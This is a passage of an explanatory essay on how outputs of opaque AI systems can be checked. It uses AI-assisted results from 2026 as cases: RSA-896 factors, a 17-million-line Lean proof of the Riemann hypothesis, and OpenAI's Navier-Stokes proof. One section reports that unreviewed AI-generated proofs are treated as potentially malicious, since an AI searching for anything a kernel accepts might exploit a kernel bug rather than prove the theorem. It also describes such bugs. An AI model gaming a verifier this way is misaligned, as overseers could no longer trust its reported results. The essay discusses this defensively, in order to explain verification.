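# When the outputs of opaque AI systems can be checked, what checking costs, and how much trust each domain warrants

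## What opacity, verification and epistemic authority mean

Artificial intelligence systems now prove theorems, read mammograms, predict the shapes of proteins and draft professional reports. Most of them are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, often billions, that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the program does well on examples. No programmer writes the rules that the network ends up following, and no one can fully read them off afterwards. Users therefore often have to accept or reject an answer without being able to follow how the system produced it.

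That predicament is older than AI. Philosophers of science studied it in computer simulations, such as climate models, which run far more calculations than any person could go through. Much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### Opacity and its sources

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so the same program can be opaque to a patient and much less so to the engineer who built it. The paper also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person cannot know because of the kind of creature they are.

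It is not obvious what counts as a "relevant element" of a process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, describes a dilemma. If a climate simulation is divided into large pieces, such as the state of the model at each moment of simulated time, a scientist can know quite a lot about every piece, so the simulation does not seem opaque. If it is divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already proposed that a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the process by hand, however it is divided, but still finds the definition too narrow, because opacity also includes the difficulty of understanding why a result came out as it did. For questions about checking, it is mostly enough to use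 the narrower idea that a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that bear on whether its result is right.

People can lack that knowledge for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), a much-cited paper on machine learning, distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, where a company keeps the formula behind its product to itself; disclosure would solve this problem. The second is lack of expertise, as when the code is public but the patient cannot read it; the solution is to learn to read code or hire someone who can. The third is complexity. Even a specialist who could see every number in a large neural network could not trace why it gave one answer and not another, and neither disclosure nor training would change that. Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who discusses Burrell in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*,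 concludes that a policy on opacity should depend on where the opacity comes from.

Opacity also depends on time. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a process as opaque when the responsible person cannot follow its steps in a timely manner. If an audit takes a month, the process is still opaque to a doctor who has to decide tonight.

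### Checking an output, validating a system, inspecting a process

If a program classifies a mole as a melanoma, the doctor can remove the mole and send it to a pathologist. This is an output check, a test of one particular result, regardless of what produced it. The pathologist does not need to know whether the suspicion came from a neural network or a dermatologist. The biopsy supplies the ground truth, the fact against which people finally judge the output. An output check can give very strong grounds for believing the result it tests, but it gives little support to the next result, and it does not help where the ground truth comes too late to matter.

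The hospital could instead look at how the program did on ten thousand earlier moles. This is system validation, which provides evidence of how often a system is right over many cases. People use that evidence to justify trusting results that nobody checks individually. Validation measures reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) uses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, in which a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A thermometer that is accurate to within half a degree on 99 readings out of 100 is reliable for household purposes, even if its owner has no idea how thermometers work.

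A test's high overall accuracy can mislead people about whether a particular result is right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. It flags 95 of the ill people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct, even though the test is right in 95% of all cases. A doctor looking at one alarm needs the 16% figure but may well have seen only the 95% figure.

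If the test reported its own confidence, it should report about 16% for those alarms. It would then be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Schmidt and Blatt describe a screen on which a robot's software labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may feel certain that the object is a door, while someone who knows the limits of such software will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. That seems right wherever a person reads the output and forms a belief about it.

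A system can also score well without detecting what it is meant to detect. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, though Durán reads it as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance, and they took this to rule out the possibility that it had merely learned quirks of its examples. Durán concludes that none of this justifies believing that somebody is a criminal because of their face. The labels recorded who had a conviction or was wanted by the police, which is a poor ground truth for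 criminality, and success within one collection of photographs doesn't show which features of them the network used.

Process inspection means examining the steps by which a system got from its input to its output. For a ten-line proof, this is as good as checking the output, because a reader who follows every line also confirms the result. Inspecting a neural network usually reveals only fragments of the process. One well-known tool, LIME, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. In Durán's example, a program predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME identifies sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. This is useful to know, but it doesn't confirm that the patient has flu.

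Durán goes further and holds that justifying an output by the very functions that produced it is circular. This is a bit hasty, because inspection can expose a bad reason, though it is worse at confirming that an answer is right. For instance, it could show that the face classifier depends on features with no scientific bearing on crime, and Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanation methods could use them this way.

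Evidence of any of these kinds is worth more when it is independent, meaning that its errors have different causes from those of the thing being checked and that whoever produced it has no stake in the result. Asking a stranger to redo a calculator's sum on paper provides an independent check, which pressing the equals key again does not. Few users of an AI system can arrange such a check themselves, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that most must depend on certification by institutions set up for the purpose.

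### A check that opacity does not touch

For some problems, checking the output is so easy and conclusive that opacity doesn't matter. Suppose the task is to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. One person might try dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Another might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A third might guess. Anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, without knowing how the factors were found.

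A certificate is extra material, delivered with an answer, that lets someone else confirm the answer with far less work than finding it. For example, if a machine outputs that 8,051 is not prime and includes the factors 83 and 97, a doubter can confirm this by multiplying them. Without the factors, the doubter would have to repeat the search.

The same thing happens with much larger numbers. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product, and the company behind it once published a list of such products as a public challenge. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored one of them, RSA-896, which is 896 binary digits long, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis ran the search on idle graphics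 processors (GPUs) and that the result was the second record in sixteen days. The search took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

In the earlier of the two records, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with AI coding agents helping to write and tune the software. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the work took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost some $414,000 at the prices Lu used. The software ran an old algorithm, the general number field sieve, which collects numerical relations and then combines them using a matrix. In this case there were 8.3 billion distinct relations and about 656 million matrix rows, far too many for a person to read through.

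*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit challenge number and two 135-digit factors with almost no other text, and a reader needs only these numbers to check that the factors multiply to the challenge number. Part of the check is easy to do by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391. This is weak evidence on its own, since a wrong pair of odd numbers, neither ending in 5, would pass about one time in 400. A computer can calculate the full product in a tiny fraction of a second. Long multiplication on paper would take 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which would probably be about a week of tedious work.

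The trusted base of a check is everything that must work correctly for the check's result to be reliable. Here it consists of a way of multiplying and an accurate copy of the challenge number. It doesn't include Claude or the code and hardware used in the search, because if any of these had gone wrong, the search would have produced no factors or a pair with the wrong product.

Multiplying the two factors does not show whether they are prime, which takes a separate test that is also quick. It also does not show how the factors were found. The Straits Times reports that the work gave no faster way to break modern encryption, and nobody could have learned that by multiplying.

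The gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it tends to be narrower outside pure mathematics. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for AI agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. One question asks for a video game from 1992 that fits a string of odd facts about the other games in its series. Finding the game is laborious, but checking a proposed title against each fact is easy. On questions like this, GLM-4.5 used its search tools an average of about 75 times to find an answer and 18 times to check one, compared with about 17 and 11 on another set that needed less searching. The checker was itself a language model that reported a confidence score, so its approval is much weaker evidence than a completed multiplication.

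### Authority, trust and reliance

When people cannot check an output, they may still have reason to accept it on the source's word. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than a person to judge some matter that the person has reason to defer to it. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) grounds this reason in the aims of the person who defers. On Zagzebski's account, people are justified in taking a belief on authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach a true belief that way than by trying to work the matter out themselves.

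The philosopher Christoph Jäger defines an authority relative to a particular person, domain, time, and goal, such as true belief or understanding. The person must believe, correctly, that the source is in a much better position and is therefore able and prepared to help with that goal. Authority is therefore not the same as expertise. A decent second-year student can be an authority for a beginner, and a professor need not be one for an equally good colleague. The goal matters for opaque machines because a system might be an excellent source of true beliefs about, say, the shapes of proteins but provide no understanding of why proteins fold as they do. Philosophers also disagree about preemption, the view that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them.

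Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. Reliance requires only the expectation that something will perform, as when people rely on a shelf to hold their books. Trust also counts on the other party's good will, which is why people feel betrayed when a friend reveals their secret but only annoyed when a shelf gives way. People can defer to a machine without trusting it in this sense, and it is at best unclear whether a program has any good will. Writers on AI often use "trust" for both attitudes. When they ask how much trust an output deserves, they usually mean how confident someone should be that it is right before relying on it.

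A doctor reading an AI's diagnosis, or a mathematician with an AI's proof too long to read, needs to know whether anyone can check it before the decision is due and what the check would require. If nobody checks it, they need to know how much trust is enough, given the consequences of a mistake.

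## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof too long for anyone to read

Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 with one multiplication, but most mathematical results need a longer argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, so nobody is likely ever to read it in full. By the next afternoon, the maintainers of the checking software had certified it as correct.

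The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which one counts (for a million, the square root is 1,000). Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a point on a plane) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points lie on a single vertical line, where the horizontal coordinate, or real part, is 1/2. Before 2026 mathematicians had confirmed this by computer for trillions of zeros. One zero off the line, however far out, would still make the hypothesis false, so this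 record is not a proof, though it would have settled the matter in most sciences.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of the serious work to 6 October and the decisive step to 15 November, and reports that the finished code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day without a day off, would need more than sixteen years to read it. Asking the author to explain the proof would not help much either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote, in the four-page note that came with the code, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that the work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. The proof also uses methods from outside Alpöge's field, and Alpöge admits to not fully understanding them.

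### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and the program checks every step. Mathematicians have built a shared Lean library, Mathlib, of definitions and theorems that anyone can build on.

A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis begins with a formal statement of it, which takes up one line in Mathlib. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it a placeholder value there and excludes that point from the hypothesis.

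The proof itself comes next, in a form called a proof term. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair whose first half is a proof of P and whose second half is a proof of Q. For example, the proof term for the claim that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes any such pair and returns a new pair with the halves swapped.

A small program called the kernel then computes what the term proves. The second half of the old pair proves Q and the first half proves P, so the new pair proves "Q and P". This matches the claim, so the kernel accepts the term. Without the swap, the kernel would have computed "P and Q" and rejected the term because it did not match the claim. The kernel checks the Riemann proof in the same way, though that proof is enormously longer.

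Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. People and AI systems write in a more convenient language, and a much larger part of Lean translates this into terms. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing of the business and only checks whether the books balance. If the translator or Claude makes a mistake that produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust either of them.

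Lean also has three standard axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. Roughly, the first lets people treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets them pick an object from any collection they have shown not to be empty. The third, used for sorting objects into classes, makes two classes equal when their members are related in the right way. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely. A careless or dishonest author could add a fourth axiom, such as the Riemann hypothesis itself, and then "prove" the hypothesis in one step. An author could also use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, called "sorry". A single command would reveal either one, because it lists every axiom on which a theorem depends.

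### Four questions about the code

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement certifying the proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through the same four questions.

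Only people can settle whether the statement is right, because a kernel cannot detect a specification error. It helped that neither Alpöge nor Claude had written the statement. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had reviewed it. According to HeadTopics, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This was a sensible extra test, since a subtly wrong definition of zeta would probably have prevented those derivations.

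To compile the code, Lean must translate all of it into proof terms without an error. Dozens of people compiled it, and they all obtained the same file of proof terms. Sutherland (2026) published a log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* showing that all 175,187 modules (Lean's name for the files) compiled without errors. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in use with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the library.

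A proof can compile and be labelled "Riemann hypothesis" without proving the Riemann hypothesis. For example, an author could define something trivial, call it "zeta", and prove that all of its zeros lie on the critical line. To rule this out, the checkers wrote a separate "challenge" file that contains the statement, imports only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. They then compared it with the submitted code using Lean's *Comparator*. According to its documentation, this tool checks that every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, is the same in both files. A second tool, written separately, made the same comparison. Both tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem is the same as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

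The kernels then had to check whether the proof was valid. Sutherland's list of axioms contained only the standard three. Several programs checked the proof terms, and the communities reported "full confidence" in the result.

### Why the file had to be inert, and why one checker was not enough

Lean's official guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is reasonable because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find a flaw in the kernel instead of a proof, without any intention to deceive.

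Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean compiles them, and such a program could in principle alter the statement, interfere with the checker or take over the computer. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a plain list of all the definitions and proof terms. An export contains only data for another program to read, so people could check it without running any code from the original files.

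An export also lets people check a proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote, which matters because kernels have bugs. In July 2026 the developers fixed a bug that Ramana Kumar had discovered. It let a specially written program get a proof of any statement, even a false one, past the official kernel. According to the Lean release note, this worked even under the comparison procedure described above. A separate kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, did not have the bug.

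Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. This is right for accidental errors but less reassuring about deliberate ones, because Kumar also wrote a false proof that exploited both the bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so a single file got past both programs.

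In *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes another separately written checker, Mario Carneiro argues that everyone makes mistakes however hard they try, and that the only remedies are testing, independent rewriting and formal verification. Lean's developers have pursued all three. A public test bench, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36 entries in more than a dozen programming languages by late November. It runs each of them on valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones, all of which the official kernel rejected. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. In the Arena they gave no answer on a few of the invalid proofs but accepted none. They are much harder to fool with a malicious file than another ordinary kernel would be, and both accepted the Riemann proof.

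### What the check cost

The export of the Riemann proof is 61.6 gigabytes and contains about 1.47 million definitions and theorems. Sutherland's log records the status at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release.

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the source | no errors in 175,187 modules | finished 16:43 UTC |
| Official kernel, module by module | accepted all | finished about 18:17 UTC |
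| nanoda, on the export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche (current version), on the export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on the compiled files | accepted all | finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron (older versions) | no verdict | – |
| Official kernel, on the export | still running | – |

On a single thread (one of the streams of work that a processor runs in parallel), at the same efficiency, nanoda would have needed about 37 hours and con-leche about three and a half. Anyone can repeat the con-leche run with about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have but not much for a rented server. The run takes far less work than the six weeks of research by a mathematician and a frontier AI system.

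The older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. This is the right behaviour for a checker and is not evidence against the proof. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it.

The official kernel uses only one thread, so it took much longer to check the whole export. The joint statement, published at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, lists it among the programs that had checked the export, so someone had completed a run by then. Sutherland's own log still showed some full replays in progress on the afternoon of 22 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. Xataka later reported that all the kernels had accepted the proof.

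Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is related to the system that helped find the proof. On their own, those checks would not be independent. But Sutherland published the logs, the files and a digital fingerprint of each file, dozens of other people compiled the code themselves, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

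### What remains in the trusted base

The Lean guide lists the assumptions that remain after its most thorough procedure: that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the comparison tool works, that malicious code cannot escape the sealed environment in which it compiles, and that the statement has no mistakes. The checks on the Riemann proof reduced the reliance on most of these assumptions.

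The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron reduce the question about the logic to the soundness of set theory, where a contradiction would undermine most of mathematics along with this theorem. No particular kernel has to be correct any longer, as long as at least one is right about this file. Someone who downloads the export does not need to compile the original code, so they no longer have to trust the sealed environment either.

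A formal proof about con-leche covers the program as written, so the compiler, operating system and processor must still be trusted to run it faithfully. (A random hardware fault is not a serious worry, since it is unlikely to recur on dozens of machines.) The program that produces the exports is a more interesting risk. It wrote the files that nanoda and con-leche read, as well as the challenge file, so a fault that distorted the statement in the same way on both sides of the comparison could go undetected. Lean4lean gives some protection because it read the compiled files directly. Assumptions could also be hidden in the code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) used a bug outside the kernel, present in Lean up to the version Alpöge used, to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, but the list of axioms revealed the trick.

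The trusted base also includes the one-line statement, which people have to read. Claude, Alpöge and the 250,000 pages are outside it, so the export would still be a proof even if every one of those pages were nonsense.

### Does an unread proof make mathematics an empirical science?

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before Lean existed. Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) discusses the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check.

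Tymoczko held that a proof must be convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can go through it from start to finish. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed that the machine had done what its program required, and they based that belief on engineering and experience, much as people do when they trust a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that if the four-colour theorem counts as proved, then people know at least one theorem by a kind of experiment, and the concept of proof has changed.

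Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius named Simon. At first Simon publishes wonderful proofs, but later he announces results that nobody else can follow, and his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. They may have excellent evidence that Simon is always right, but this is evidence about Simon, not a proof of his results. Tymoczko thought that accepting "the computer says" was no different in kind.

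Alpöge's proof is a starker example than Appel and Haken's. In 1976 people understood the strategy and used the computer only to check the cases, but when Alpöge's proof was certified, nobody had surveyed most of the argument. Although anyone can inspect any step, the proof as a whole is opaque to everyone, in Humphreys's sense.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that if relying on a calculation makes a theorem empirical, much of mathematics was empirical already. People have always used long calculations in their proofs and trusted that they or their assistants had done them correctly.

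Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) goes further, arguing that a person can learn a theorem from a computer without the knowledge becoming empirical. Burge separates what makes a belief possible from what justifies it. A mathematician needs eyes to read a proof and memory to retain its early steps, but nobody concludes that the theorem rests on facts about eyesight. Burge holds that people are similarly entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement can extend to a computer's output. On his view, the perception needed to read the output is not part of the justification for believing it.

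This is hard to apply to the Riemann proof because of the condition "unless they have reason to doubt it", since people did have reasons. The kernel had contained a serious bug as recently as July, and the proof came from a source that Lean's own guide treats as potentially malicious. To remove those doubts, the checkers compared files from dozens of machines and ran programs with different histories, which is clearly empirical evidence. Teller seems right that a proof nobody has read can still be a proof, but Tymoczko seems to me closer than Burge to the truth about how people know this one is correct.

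It is less clear that this should bother anyone. The alternative to empirical evidence about machines is empirical evidence about referees, which can also leave doubt, as it did with the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied partly on a large computer calculation. Xataka recounts that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and then said they were "99%" certain it was correct. They had found no mistake but could check no further, and a one percent chance of error is large for a theorem. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced a project to formalize the proof, and he finished it in August 2014.

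The Riemann proof was certified about a day after its release, and Sutherland put the chance of an error at approximately zero. Comparing it with Hales's proof slightly favors the machines, because Hales's team had to translate a human argument into formal language, which was most of the work, while Alpöge and Claude released a proof already written in formal language. Still, the Riemann proof, which no one had read, left less doubt than Hales's original proof did after twelve experts had studied it for four years.

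Human proofs have a shortfall too. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes a remark that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made in the same year as Tymoczko's paper, that for almost all theorems, no deduction in formal logic "ever took place or ever will". Mathematicians survey such proofs and trust that someone could formalize them, whereas the Riemann proof is formalized but too long for anyone to survey.

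### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

For some purposes it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its answers were guaranteed only if the hypothesis also held for certain relatives of the zeta function, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code covers those as well, so the guarantee is now unconditional, and people can rely on it without understanding the proof.

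But mathematicians want more than this from a proof. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) points out that formal verification establishes whether a statement follows from given assumptions under the rules of the system, not why the argument works or which of its ideas are essential. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) argues that certification let mathematicians give a public account of their grounds for accepting the theorem. Understanding, in the paper's sense, requires a grasp of how the ideas depend on one another that is clear enough for people to question them. This proof does not cover the corresponding hypothesis for many L-functions other than Dirichlet's, and someone who knew why the argument works would be better able to say whether it extends to them.

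Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalize the proof, compiled the code and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Specialists had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the formal version could add only certainty. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, certainty came before understanding, and the new ideas are somewhere in the code.

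*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's worry about earlier AI solutions. People who find a proof slowly learn a lot from the dead ends about the surrounding mathematics and which tools work where, and they miss this when a machine goes straight to the answer. Schliesser expects checking to become harder and more expensive as that understanding declines. The Riemann case suggests that this need not happen to the check for correctness, which took a few minutes of computing once the tools existed. The check still depends on experts, who had to vet Mathlib's definition and write the kernels.

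Mathematicians have begun to work on explaining the proof. Alpöge, who wrote of presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", wants to understand it better, simplify it and write it up. Rubinstein has released a draft that explains the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and other researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter arguments that specialists can follow. Koberda calls this kind of work digestion, in which mathematicians reprove, simplify and generalize a result and connect it to other things until it becomes familiar. Tao expects it to take some time.

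The formal proof will at least help them. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's that he still had some doubts about. Johan Commelin led the team that checked it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified the proof with only minor corrections, and also simplified it, without fully understanding it. This is possible because the kernel checks every change to a formal proof, whereas no one can safely change a proof on paper without understanding the argument. Someone who suspects that a long passage of a formal proof could be shorter can write a shorter version and find out at once whether it works.

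The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Although con-leche checked the proof in just over three minutes, people may need about two years to understand how it works.

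## The Navier-Stokes proof: whether the right statement was checked

When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, and people could agree that the statement meant what Riemann had meant. OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, released about ten weeks earlier, also came with a Lean proof. Mathematicians accept the theorem but disagree about whether it answers the question they wanted answered.

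The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. They relate the acceleration at each point to the pressure, the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and any outside force, such as gravity. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about ninety years mathematicians could not tell whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid does this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blow-up.

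According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running on an unreleased model began work on 1 September. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the proof follows a strategy close to that of Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The proof also set off a quarrel over credit with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had just proved related results.

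### Four ways to win the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem since 2000. The current version of its official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | none | every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
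| B | repeating, like a pattern of identical boxes | none | the same as A |
| C | infinite | any smooth force | for some smooth start and some force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | repeating | any smooth force | the same as C |

A and C could both be true. Disproving A would take a smooth start that leads to a breakdown with no force. Such an example would also prove C, because zero counts as a smooth force, but a breakdown that needs a force would leave A open. Fefferman says he chose four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

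OpenAI proved C and D. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) restate the theorem in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that takes a fluid from complete rest to unbounded speed near a single point. The total energy stays finite.

It is easy to find a force that produces almost any given flow. One puts the flow into the equations and calls whatever is left over the force. OpenAI's force comes from this procedure. The hard part is keeping the force smooth, because a flow that becomes infinitely fast usually needs an infinite force.

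A much simpler equation shows how terms that become infinite have to cancel for the force to stay smooth. Suppose that an object's acceleration equals the square of its speed plus an outside force. If the speed is 2/(1 − t), the acceleration is 2/(1 − t)² and the squared speed is 4/(1 − t)², so the force has to be −2/(1 − t)², which becomes infinite at time 1. If the speed is 1/(1 − t), the acceleration and the squared speed are both 1/(1 − t)², so the object reaches infinite speed at time 1 with no outside force. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous near the centre, but they cancel well enough to leave a smooth force.

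### Why some mathematicians call the force a loophole

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem about the equations is not. Most specialists had been thinking about A, and wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that they usually left out the force because they assumed a blow-up would be much the same with or without it. On that assumption, it hardly mattered whether someone proved C or disproved A.

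Córdoba defends the force on the grounds that every known fluid is under some outside force. That is true, but gravity is much simpler than the force in the proof. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin and colleagues showed that a force this simple could not have worked in the proof. Their theorem covers real-analytic forces, which roughly means forces whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. A uniform pull is real-analytic, as is zero force. A force that fades smoothly to exactly zero outside some ball is not, because being zero outside the ball would require it to be zero inside too.

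The argument starts from the fact that OpenAI's flow is perfectly symmetric about an axis in a small core around the point of breakdown. If the force were real-analytic, the flow would also be real-analytic at each moment before the breakdown, so its symmetry would have to extend well beyond the core. Constantin and colleagues prove that a symmetric flow whose speed grows within the same limits as OpenAI's cannot break down.

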